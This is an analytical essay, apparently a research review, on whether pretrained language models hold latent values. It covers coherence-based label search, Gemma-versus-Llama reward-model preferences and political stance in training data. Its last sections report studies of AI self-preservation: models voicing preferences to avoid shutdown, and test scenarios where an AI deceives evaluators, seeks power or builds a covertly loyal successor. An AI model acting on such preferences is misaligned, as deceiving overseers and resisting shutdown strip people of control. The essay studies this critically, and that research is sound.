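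One way human judgments could have reached the model, despite the claim that nobody supplied them, is through the rule about contradictions. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, on the misconceptions benchmark ICM treated two answers to a question as consistent only if they got the same label when their correct labels were the same, and different labels when they weren't. If four wrong answers name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, the model must accept or reject all four, so if one is obviously wrong, it can infer that the others are too. A rule that A can't be better than B while B is better than A doesn't reveal the correct labels in this way. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the penalty for contradictions in general terms but don't state which of the Norm Bank's yes-or-no claims count as contradicting each other, so a leak there is hard to rule out.

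The other way is through the training data. ETHICS has been on GitHub since 2020, and both benchmarks are older than all four models. The benchmarks aren't independent, because the Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS. Some of the longer commonsense cases in ETHICS come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly, so a model could have been trained on the verdicts without being trained on the benchmark.

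Wen and colleagues address the same worry about their own tasks by noting that base models scored near chance when asked directly, which would be odd if they had memorised the answers. I don't find this very reassuring, since a prompt that fails to elicit what a model knows could also fail to elicit memorised answers. Their better evidence is that ICM also worked on private data for training an assistant, which the base model could not have seen, though this doesn't show that the moral benchmarks were absent from its training data. The ETHICS scores are more helpful. All parts of the dataset were released together, so a model that had memorised it should have made large gains on the utilitarian items too. The small gains there are evidence against memorisation of the whole dataset, but not against the model having read the Reddit threads. Testing newly written scenarios would be a simple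 way to settle this.

Even if the judgments come from the base model, they may reflect knowledge of what people think rather than the model's own values. The Norm Bank is explicitly a record of its participants' views, and *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* presents ETHICS as a test of "basic knowledge of ethics".

There are two good replies. The first is that the claim only requires knowledge, since a model can be capable of moral judgment without endorsing the judgments. That seems right to me, but it means the result isn't about values. The second, more ambitious reply is that the Norm Bank prompts describe nobody in particular, so the labels are some evidence that the model leans toward conventional morality. But "I think" still implies a writer, and most writers hold conventional views about quitting without notice.

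"Reasoning" is also a strong word for what the scores measure. A model needs little more than a sense of which acts people disapprove of to recognise that it was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. Tone alone could separate many such cases. The utilitarian items are harder to solve this way. In one, both statements describe an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles each time or gets tired enough to nap. Gains were smallest on these items, as we would expect if the search had mostly found approval and disapproval. However, the benchmark was filtered to remove many scenarios that a model could solve from superficial cues, and the gains may also be smaller because people agree less about the utilitarian items.

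### When several labellings are coherent

ICM finds a concept only if it is salient, meaning that the task readily evokes it in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems. They defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. ICM could therefore miss an unusual value that is present in a model, because a more familiar idea of what is good would produce more coherent labels.

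*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when two concepts compete. Its closest substitute for ICM, which it did not run, was bootstrapped prompting. This method uses a model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, and gives labels of similar accuracy to ICM's with much less compute.

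One of their datasets consists of political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political stance. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method, including bootstrapped prompting, produced labels that matched political stance better. On a second dataset, of online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness even when the prompt asked about explicitness, but bootstrapped prompting tracked explicitness better. The wording of the question can therefore direct this kind of search, but not reliably.

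The experiment most relevant to values mixed mathematics solutions with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to be done. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but all the methods were roughly equally confident in both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary, reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal claims as correct.

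This probably reflects a latent liberal tilt in the base model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, but it doesn't show how strong the tilt is. In the version that Shrivastava and colleagues describe, each round's examples are half true and half false, so the model has to divide the claims somehow, and party is an obvious way to do it. A slight initial preference could then decide which party's claims get "True", and each round would reinforce it. ICM has the same limitation because it picks the more likely label each time, so a 52% leaning and a 98% leaning can produce identical labels.

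Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran ICM on base models separately for 13 countries and for Democrats, Republicans and Independents, naming the group each time. They gave the resulting labels to a chat model as examples and had it predict the group's answers to other survey questions. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy was 71.7% for countries and 81.9% for political groups, about the same as with labels from the real surveys (71.2% and 81.0%). Since a single base model can supply coherent opinions for Turkey and Jordan, or for Democrats and Republicans, coherence can't be what makes one of these sets of opinions the model's own.

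The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or political Independents, and it lowered accuracy for Brazil. Examples from the smallest OLMo 3 model made predictions worse on three of four datasets. For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues then used four real survey answers to fix the labels of a few questions where the model was least certain. Accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points while the coherence score fell, which shows that the original search had found a set of opinions that was more coherent than the real one but wrong.

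Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when such searches succeed. They define coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, which is the probability of the first answer times that of the second given the first, and so on. Pretraining supplies the guidance that an unsupervised search seems to lack, so the results should be accurate when the model's expectations closely match whatever produced the correct answers. This fits the results here, which were good on everyday norms that people write about constantly and poor on Nigerian opinion. Qiu and colleagues compare the process to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for revising principles and particular judgments until they agree. Philosophers have long worried that judgments supported only by each other are circular, and a base model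 trained on text expressing many moralities could reach several such equilibria.

The difference between their definition and ICM's score matters when measuring a model's tilt. As an invented example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to two claims both being true, 0.38 to both being false, and 0.01 to each mixed case. If both are labelled true, each label has a probability of 0.60 / 0.61 = 0.98 given the other. If both are labelled false, the probability is 0.38 / 0.39 = 0.97. ICM's measure of predictability barely separates the two labellings, although the model assigns one of them more than one and a half times the probability of the other. To measure the tilt, a tester should therefore compare the joint probabilities of rival labellings, with no persona in the prompt. The tester would also have to reorder the claims and reverse their wording, because the first answer in the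 sequence has no examples before it and the model may be biased towards answering "True".

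## Value differences between base models

Reordering and rewording a question removes only the format biases the tester has thought of. Comparing two base models on identical prompts can remove others, because a bias that affects both models equally cancels out when their answers are compared.

Suppose a tester asks two base models to name the greatest thing in the world in one word. Both put most of their probability on "The", as if starting a sentence. In this invented example, Model 1 gives "love" 0.008 and "freedom" 0.002, while Model 2 gives each 0.006. Model 1's answers are hard to interpret alone, since "love" might be four times as likely just because it is a common word. The odds of "freedom" against "love" are 0.25 in Model 1 and 1 in Model 2, so Model 2 favours "freedom" by a factor of four relative to Model 1. The commonness of "love" doesn't affect this factor if it multiplies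 the word's odds by the same amount in both models.

The result is only relative. Model 2 is indifferent between the two words, and it seems to favour freedom only because Model 1 favours love. The comparison also won't fully cancel a bias that is stronger in one model than in the other. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models census questions, the differences between base models came almost entirely from format biases, so a simple comparison of those answers would have measured almost nothing but those biases. Asking for a word instead of a letter at least avoids the bias toward "A".

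### What reward models prefer

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. They began with reward models that other developers had built from the two families.

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, which is higher for better replies. To make one, developers usually start from an existing language model and train it on pairs of replies in which one has been marked as better. If the two replies get scores r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that the first is better is

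1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgments more likely. The developers can then use the scores to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. A reward model is supposed to reflect the judgments in its training data, so two reward models with the same data should have much the same preferences, whatever language model each started from.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had already cast doubt on this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. A reward model built on Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, while one that the same developer built on Llama with the same preference data scored forms of "freedom" highest. However,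 the Llama model scored "freedom" only slightly above "LOVE", at 3.36 to 3.25.

The 2026 study tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, with 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. The researchers took their answer words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

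When the question was positive, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher than the Llama models did. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was between 0.40 and 0.43. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect, though by the usual convention it lies between small (0.2) and medium (0.5). If the ranks were normally distributed, a d of 0.4 would mean that a randomly chosen result from the higher group ranked above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

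The Llama reward models favoured agency more than the Gemma reward models did, but their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the top ten, while the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

Model size could explain some of the difference. Three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama reward model has more than 8 billion. The researchers then looked for the source of the difference in the language models themselves, comparing a Gemma and a Llama model of similar size.

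### The same difference in pretrained models

Christian and colleagues used the same 54 questions to measure the probabilities that the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns. In both versions, for positive questions, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions.

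The reversal matters because it removes a second kind of bias. Suppose Llama simply uses "freedom" and "success" more than Gemma does. It would then rank agency words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. To separate this habit from a leaning, the tester first works out how many more places Llama ranks agency above communion than Gemma does, then subtracts the figure for negative questions from the figure for positive ones. If Llama's advantage for agency is 10 places in both cases, the result is 0. If it is 10 places for positive questions and −8 for negative ones, the result is 18. (These numbers are invented.)

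This is a three-way interaction between the type of word, the model and the direction of the question. An F statistic compares the size of such an effect with the unexplained variation, and averages about 1 when there is no effect. F was 58.3 for the tuned models and 43.2 for the pretrained ones (p < 0.001 for both).

An F of 43.2 is strong evidence that these two pretrained models differ on this question, but much weaker evidence about the model families or about values in general. The test's 208 degrees of freedom correspond to 216 median ranks (54 questions, two types of word, two models). The questions are close paraphrases of each other, such as "the best thing ever" and "the best thing of all time", so the test mainly shows that the difference persists when the question is reworded.

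The ranks also include tokens that a base model may seldom produce. In the earlier paper, Christian and colleagues found that the most likely next tokens in most Gemma base models were words like "The", "I" and "A", though "Pizza" and "Chocolate" also ranked high in some of them. When they subtracted each token's log probability for the "worst" question from its log probability for the "best" question, the differences began to form a scale from love to despair in the newer and larger models. A base model can therefore have a leaning among its less likely answers that a tester would miss by looking only at the top few tokens.

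### Treating the difference as a reward

Choosing the words in advance limits the test to values the tester already has in mind. To search the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as a reward model.

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. Developers usually train a language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. For a prompt x and a reply y, training looks for the model π that maximises

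average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where r is the reward, KL measures how far the new distribution is from the old one, and β sets the size of the penalty. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best solution is

π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

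r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so the log ratio of the two models' probabilities is enough to recover the ranking of replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used this link between language models and rewards to train models without a separate reward model.

In an invented example, a model assigns probability 0.6 to "love", 0.2 to "freedom" and 0.2 to everything else. Training rewards "freedom" with 1 point and other answers with 0, and β is 1. After training, the probabilities are 0.447 for "love", 0.405 for "freedom" and 0.149 for the rest. The log ratio of new to old probability is 0.70 for "freedom" and −0.30 for "love". These log ratios differ by 1, which equals the difference between the two words' rewards.

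The same formula works for two models that were trained separately, provided that both give every reply some probability. It then describes the reward that would turn one model into the other. Llama wasn't made by training Gemma, so this implicit reward describes how the two models differ but not how the difference arose. For replies longer than one word, the tester adds up the log ratios of the tokens, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) shows.

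In practice, the plain log ratio has a serious fault, because it can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying it by the token's average probability in the two models. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the mixture-weighted log ratio is

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Some invented probabilities show the effect:

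| Token | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.468 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.439 |
| Fragment of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.000000001 | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

By the plain log ratio, the largest difference between these models is Llama's higher probability of writing the fragment of code, although it would do so only about once in a billion answers. The weighting reduces that score almost to zero and leaves "Freedom" and "Love" at opposite ends of the scale.

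The weighting is a drawback when the aim is to find latent values. If one base model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.004, the weighted score is only 0.003, even though the second model is four times as likely to produce the word. The measure works best for differences already visible in the models' output. For leanings among unlikely answers, comparing ranks is probably better.

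### "Freedom", "Love" and ten authority words

The researchers compared the answers of tuned Gemma 2 2B and tuned Llama 3.2 3B to the "greatest thing ever" question. Of the 85,517 tokens shared by both vocabularies, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score, at 0.504, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.386. Nobody selected these agency and communion words beforehand, so their extreme scores are good evidence that agency versus communion is one of the largest differences between the two models' answers.

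The token with the largest difference in Gemma's favour, below "Love", was a pair of asterisks, which Gemma uses to put text in bold. Comparing the models didn't cancel out this formatting habit because Llama doesn't share it to the same degree. The words don't divide perfectly between the models either, since "Friend" was sixth from the top, among the tokens that Llama favoured.

Christian and colleagues repeated this comparison for every pairing of the tuned Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with the tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, so the result isn't peculiar to the first two models compared. However, the pairs are not independent because they share models, and they all concern tuned models answering one question.

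The gap between the words also grew with the size of the Gemma model. Against the same Llama model, it was 0.89 for the smallest Gemma and 1.94 for the largest. This may mean that larger models differ more in what they favour, but it could also reflect greater certainty. If a larger Gemma puts nearly all its probability on "Love", its probability for "Freedom" must fall, and the weighted gap will grow even if it ranks the words in the same order.

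To check that the measure could find a known difference, the researchers made a positive control. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer positive questions with one of ten words associated with authority: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. They paired each word with 36 questions, for a total of 360 examples, and trained the model on them for 50 epochs. The model then answered nine new versions of the question with words from the list.

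The researchers compared this model with the original Gemma using eight measures and counted how many of the ten words appeared among each measure's top ten tokens. When the test prompts used the same chat template as the training examples, four measures, including the mixture-weighted log ratio, recovered all ten words. With a different template, the mixture-weighted log ratio tied for best with a log ratio weighted by the second model's probability alone. Christian and colleagues preferred the mixture because swapping the two models reverses its ranking. Of the moral word lists they checked, only the one with the authority words scored above zero.

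This control is a useful but easy test. The two models differed only in the added training, which was heavy enough to change almost every answer. Gemma and Llama also differ in their data, vocabulary and formatting, and a latent value might be far weaker than the trained preference. The added training also taught the model to favor certain words rather than to respect authority in general, and nobody tested whether the altered model gave more obedient advice. The control shows that the measure can detect a preference for certain answers, but not that such a preference amounts to a value.

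### How much preference data removes the difference

If the difference between Gemma and Llama is only superficial, training both on the same preferences should remove it quickly. Christian and colleagues tested this by building reward models from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used identical settings and updated only a small set of added parameters. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback.

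With Skywork, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. It levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. The two models moved toward each other. The Gemma reward model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama reward model came to favour "families" and "marriages" more and "accuracy" less.

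The quantity of data mattered much more than its source. The researchers estimate that it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap between Gemma and Llama. This limits their conclusion that pretraining creates biases that preference training "cannot readily" overcome, because that is an ordinary amount of data for training a reward model.

Two further results support the stronger conclusion. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one. Its gap from the others didn't narrow during training on Skywork and remained after about 100,000 comparisons from the other dataset. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models also differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that developer used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved the model's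 leanings too.

All of these reward models started from instruction-tuned models, so the experiment doesn't trace a leaning from pretraining through to the reward model. The evidence for a link to pretraining is that the pretrained Gemma and Llama show the same pattern. Instruction tuning could have strengthened or weakened the pattern.

### Is this only a fact about words?

A sceptic could accept these numbers but argue that they only measure word use. Llama may have been trained on more text that calls freedom the greatest thing, and completing the phrase that way doesn't show that it would favour freedom when making a choice.

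The reward models provide the best evidence that Gemma's preference for "love" is more than a habit of producing that word. A reward model grades answers instead of writing them, and it is trained on judgments of whole replies, so there would be little reason for such a habit to affect its grades. Since the reward models inherit the difference, something in the original model influences how a reward model built from it evaluates answers. A developer who trains a chatbot on those grades may pass the difference on.

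The difference therefore goes beyond text generation, but word frequency could still explain some of what the reward models inherit. In their earlier paper, Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to more frequent words. All ten models did this when asked for the best thing, and seven did when asked for the worst. After controlling for how positive each word is, the effect appeared in two models for the best thing and eight for the worst. They suggest that word frequencies may carry over from the pretrained models into the scores.

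Asking for the worst thing as well as the best helps to test whether these differences come from a general preference for certain words. For agency and communion, the difference between Gemma and Llama reversed when the question did, which such a preference can't explain. The difference for care also reversed in the 2026 study's second dictionary, which covers words about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. The Llama reward models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma ones did for both questions, which looks much more like word use than respect for authority.

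Longer answers would be a better test, but there is little evidence on them. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring answers of two or more tokens and again found forms of "love" and "life". But they ran the short searches on only one Gemma-based reward model, so the results don't show whether the difference from Llama persists in longer answers.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a choice. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model is given the expert's honest rating, from one to five stars, and picks which of eight phrases the expert would use. The researchers fitted a model from research on human politeness to these choices. In that model, a speaker gives separate weights to three aims: conveying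 the true rating, making the listener feel good, and appearing honest or kind to the right degree.

In one experiment, researchers trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama on each combination of two preference datasets and two training methods. Qwen gave more weight to conveying the truth than Llama did in every combination. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The datasets shifted the weight the models gave to different values in the expected directions, but the two models' value profiles didn't converge overall. This is evidence that differences between model families extend beyond single words, although both models had already been instruction-tuned.

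Christian and colleagues found that a Qwen reward model favoured communion words more than a Llama one did. Murthy and colleagues found that Qwen generally put slightly less weight than Llama on the listener's feelings, though we might expect it to put more if its preference for communion words reflected a broad concern for relationships. The models differ in size and the tests differ in almost everything, so the findings don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat a preference for "love" as a preference for kindness.

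A further control would compare the two base models on ordinary text that has nothing to do with what is best or worst. *Diff Mining* (2026) does something similar to find out what fine-tuning has taught a model. In a small Qwen model fine-tuned on a baking theme, the score for the token "cake" rose in almost every context. If Llama also gave "freedom" more probability than Gemma did in recipes and football reports, word use would better explain the difference. If the difference appeared mainly where someone was judging what matters, it would be a tilt in the sense used here.

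### Political stance in the training data

If a model's leanings begin in pretraining, they should be related in some way to the text it was trained on. Meta and Google have not released the training data for Llama and Gemma, so outsiders cannot check whether one dataset contains more praise of freedom than the other. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) instead studies three model families with open data: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

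They had a language model classify samples of the training documents as supporting or opposing eight policy positions, such as an expanded welfare state and restrictive migration. The stance of a dataset on an issue is

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. To measure each language model's stance, they gave it 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They presented each statement in 72 ways, including paraphrases and reversals, and sampled 30 answers each time.

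The headline result is a correlation of 0.88 between the stance of the data and the stance of the model over the eight issues. This is an average of seven pairings, only four of which involve base models:

| Model | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2 base | Pretraining | 0.88 |
| Pythia base | Pretraining | 0.66 (not significant) |
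| Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3 after preference optimisation | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Olmo 3 final instruction-tuned model | Preference data | 0.93 |

The average correlation for the four base-model pairings is 0.84. Each correlation is computed from eight points, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Olmo 3 base and its pretraining data runs from 0.62 to 0.99, and the interval for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, includes zero. Five of the seven pairings come from the Olmo 3 family.

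The base models' stances were also weak. Pythia had no significant stance on four of the eight issues, and Falcon and Olmo 3 base had none on two. Where Olmo 3 base leaned, it leaned the same way as its tuned versions, toward positions that Ceron and colleagues class as left-wing on most issues. A correlation can be high even when every stance is weak, because it measures whether the issues fall in the same order and roughly the same proportions, not how strongly the model leans. This result counts against the claim that pretrained models have no value orientation, but is compatible with a slight one.

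It is less clear that each model follows its own training data. The four pretraining and midtraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model that matches one will match the others nearly as well. The correlation might reflect a mix of opinions common to most English web text. Ceron and colleagues say they have shown an association, not a cause.

The datasets did differ in how strongly they leaned to one side on some issues, notably free-market economics and international cooperation. A more demanding test would use these differences to check whether the model with more one-sided data on an issue also gives more one-sided answers. It would be better still to train two otherwise identical base models on data that differs only in its treatment of one issue, because any difference in their answers could then come only from the data or from chance in training.

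## What a base model predicts an AI assistant will do

In an experiment of this kind, Tice and colleagues trained base models on similar web text but with different amounts of material about AI systems behaving well or badly. They then compared what the models predicted an AI would do when it had a chance to deceive people, gain power or avoid shutdown.

A model's predictions about what an AI assistant will do make up its alignment prior for the AI persona. In the test, an action counts as aligned if it respects human oversight and the developers' intentions, and as misaligned if it puts the AI's own goals or survival first.

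An alignment prior is much narrower than a value of the model as a whole. Suppose a model gives misaligned choices a probability of 0.45 for AI systems, 0.10 for nurses and 0.70 for film villains (these figures are invented). Training that lowered the probability for AI systems to 0.09 could greatly change how an assistant built from this model behaves. But if 1% of the characters the model writes are AI systems, its overall probability of a misaligned choice would fall by only 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036.

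The prompt matters as much as the persona's name. Tice and colleagues gave their test to GPT-5.2, a finished OpenAI chatbot. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when answering as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose.

For the AI persona, it is also harder to distinguish knowing about a value from having it. A model can know that nurses keep secrets without keeping any itself. But if it has learned that AI assistants keep secrets, it will tend to write an assistant that keeps them, and developers release that assistant. According to the persona selection model, later training starts from this prior about how assistants behave and updates it.

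In 2022, well before this experiment, Perez and colleagues published questionnaires, written by language models, for asking models about shutdown and goals. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a paper on changing a small model's answers about shutdown, summarises two of the earlier findings. Larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown.

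The first trend may reflect knowledge, since a larger model has learned more about how fictional AIs talk. The second suggests that assistant training strengthened the preference, but comparing models with more and less of this training doesn't show how strong the preference was in models with none. Neither trend shows which pretraining text led to the answers, but a controlled experiment can.

### Four versions of one model

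Each of the main models has 6.9 billion parameters and went through 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. There were four versions of the data:

- Unfiltered: ordinary web text, with whatever it happens to contain about AI.
- Filtered: the same text without most documents about AI. A program removed any document with a listed term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the rest.
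- Misaligned documents added: unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action.
- Aligned documents added: unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI takes the aligned action.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. It based 2,671 on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents cover only the article questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They take the form of research papers, news stories, lectures and film summaries, and explain why the AI rejected one of the two options. The textbook questions test whether the effect extends to questions without matching documents.

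In one question from the article, an AI is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals the developers specified, though the AI's own preferences may then disappear, or it can make the successor loyal to the AI's values while making it look obedient to evaluators. The prompt begins with a statement that the model is an artificial intelligence and ends just before the answer letter. The published rates are averages over eight prompt formats.

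| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

This is rare causal evidence about where a base model's leaning comes from. Ceron and colleagues found that models' political stances matched their training data, but a common mix of opinions across the web could have explained the match. Here the experimenters chose part of the training data themselves. They also knew which leaning they had tried to instill, so they could check whether the test detected it, as with a positive control.

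The drop from 45% to 9% is too large to dismiss as noise, but the rise from 45% to 51% is less certain. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so their standard errors of one or two points reflect variation between prompt formats but not between training runs.

The figures near 50% also need care, because random choices would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% is therefore a slight leaning toward aligned choices, and 51% doesn't show that a model predicts AIs will misbehave. Some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may come from format bias, because the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose options by position, which pulls its averaged score toward 50%. Even if the whole gap comes from the missing documents, the filter removed neutral discussions of AI along with hostile ones, so the gap can't be attributed to the hostile ones alone.

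### Why the misaligned documents did so little

On the textbook questions, the aligned documents cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the misaligned documents left them at 40%. One possible explanation is that the web has few stories about an AI that considers seizing power and decides against it, but already has so many about dangerous AIs that more would add little.

The timing of the documents complicates this explanation. Tice and colleagues also trained models that saw synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in a final stage that made up about 1% of training. In these models, misaligned documents raised misaligned choices on the textbook questions to 60% and 68%. These models saw about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model that had them throughout training, so a shortage of misaligned material can't explain why the documents had no effect on that model's answers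 to these questions.

The researchers have no good explanation either. In the model trained on misaligned documents throughout, the rate of misaligned choices fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The multiple-choice practice began at that point, but so did longer documents and a new mix of web text. Whatever the cause, a base model's alignment prior seems to depend heavily on its most recent training data.

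### What remains after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every version the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. They repeated the test with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the article questions:

| Synthetic documents | When the model saw them | Base model | After post-training |
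|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | | 45% | 34% |
| None, filtered | | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned | Final stage only | 74% | 43% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned | Final stage only | 1% | 9% |

The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned documents throughout narrowed from 36 points to 25, so most of it remained after more than two million training conversations. The model with misaligned documents throughout started with more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model but, surprisingly, finished with fewer, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier for later training to target. Misaligned documents that came late instead left the finished models worse than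 the unfiltered one.

A base model's score therefore doesn't reliably predict how the assistant made from it will behave. The model trained on misaligned documents scored worst of the four main base models on this test, but the assistant made from it ranked second best.

The post-training was also weak in the area the test covers, because its safety examples mostly concern users who ask for something harmful rather than AIs that deceive their developers or seek power. Without a system prompt, the model with aligned documents throughout got slightly worse, going from 9% to 13%. The tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 8% with the helpful-and-harmless prompt, so a model can reach a low rate without these synthetic documents.

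Further training on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left the models roughly as they were after post-training. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four main models gave broadly misaligned answers, and no version of the pretraining data consistently protected against this.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a stronger case for starting early. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote a constitution for an assistant and had a language model add short first-person reflections on it to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. After post-training, models trained on the reflections from the start chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the added training. These models also ranked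 truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest.

Models that saw the same reflections only at the end of pretraining showed no such change. On the risky dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. These results seem to conflict with the large effect of late documents on Tice and colleagues' base models. But Minder and colleagues tested their models after post-training, and the advantage of late documents had largely disappeared by that stage in Tice and colleagues' experiment too. The benefit of early reflections also shrank when the post-training replies didn't match the persona in the reflections, so pretraining alone didn't produce it.

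### How far the test reaches

Tice and colleagues gave every version the same practice with multiple-choice questions, so the practice alone can't explain the differences between them. But the 45% is hard to apply to other base models, which might score near 50% without this practice because they can't use the format.

The close match between the documents and the article questions is a more serious problem. A model that has read thousands of accounts of an AI facing the successor dilemma, all with the same ending, has practically seen the answer. The textbook questions only partly solve this. The same chatbot wrote both sets, they cover many of the same risks, and in the published examples the aligned option often has the AI report something to its operators or accept a limit on its power. A model could do well by learning that AIs in such scenarios defer to people. That would still change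 what it predicts about AIs, but much more narrowly than learning that they are aligned in general.

Other results from the same experiment support the narrow reading. Fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers accept that similarity to the test may be the main reason. On a separate personality test, the aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed broader traits such as openness and extraversion.

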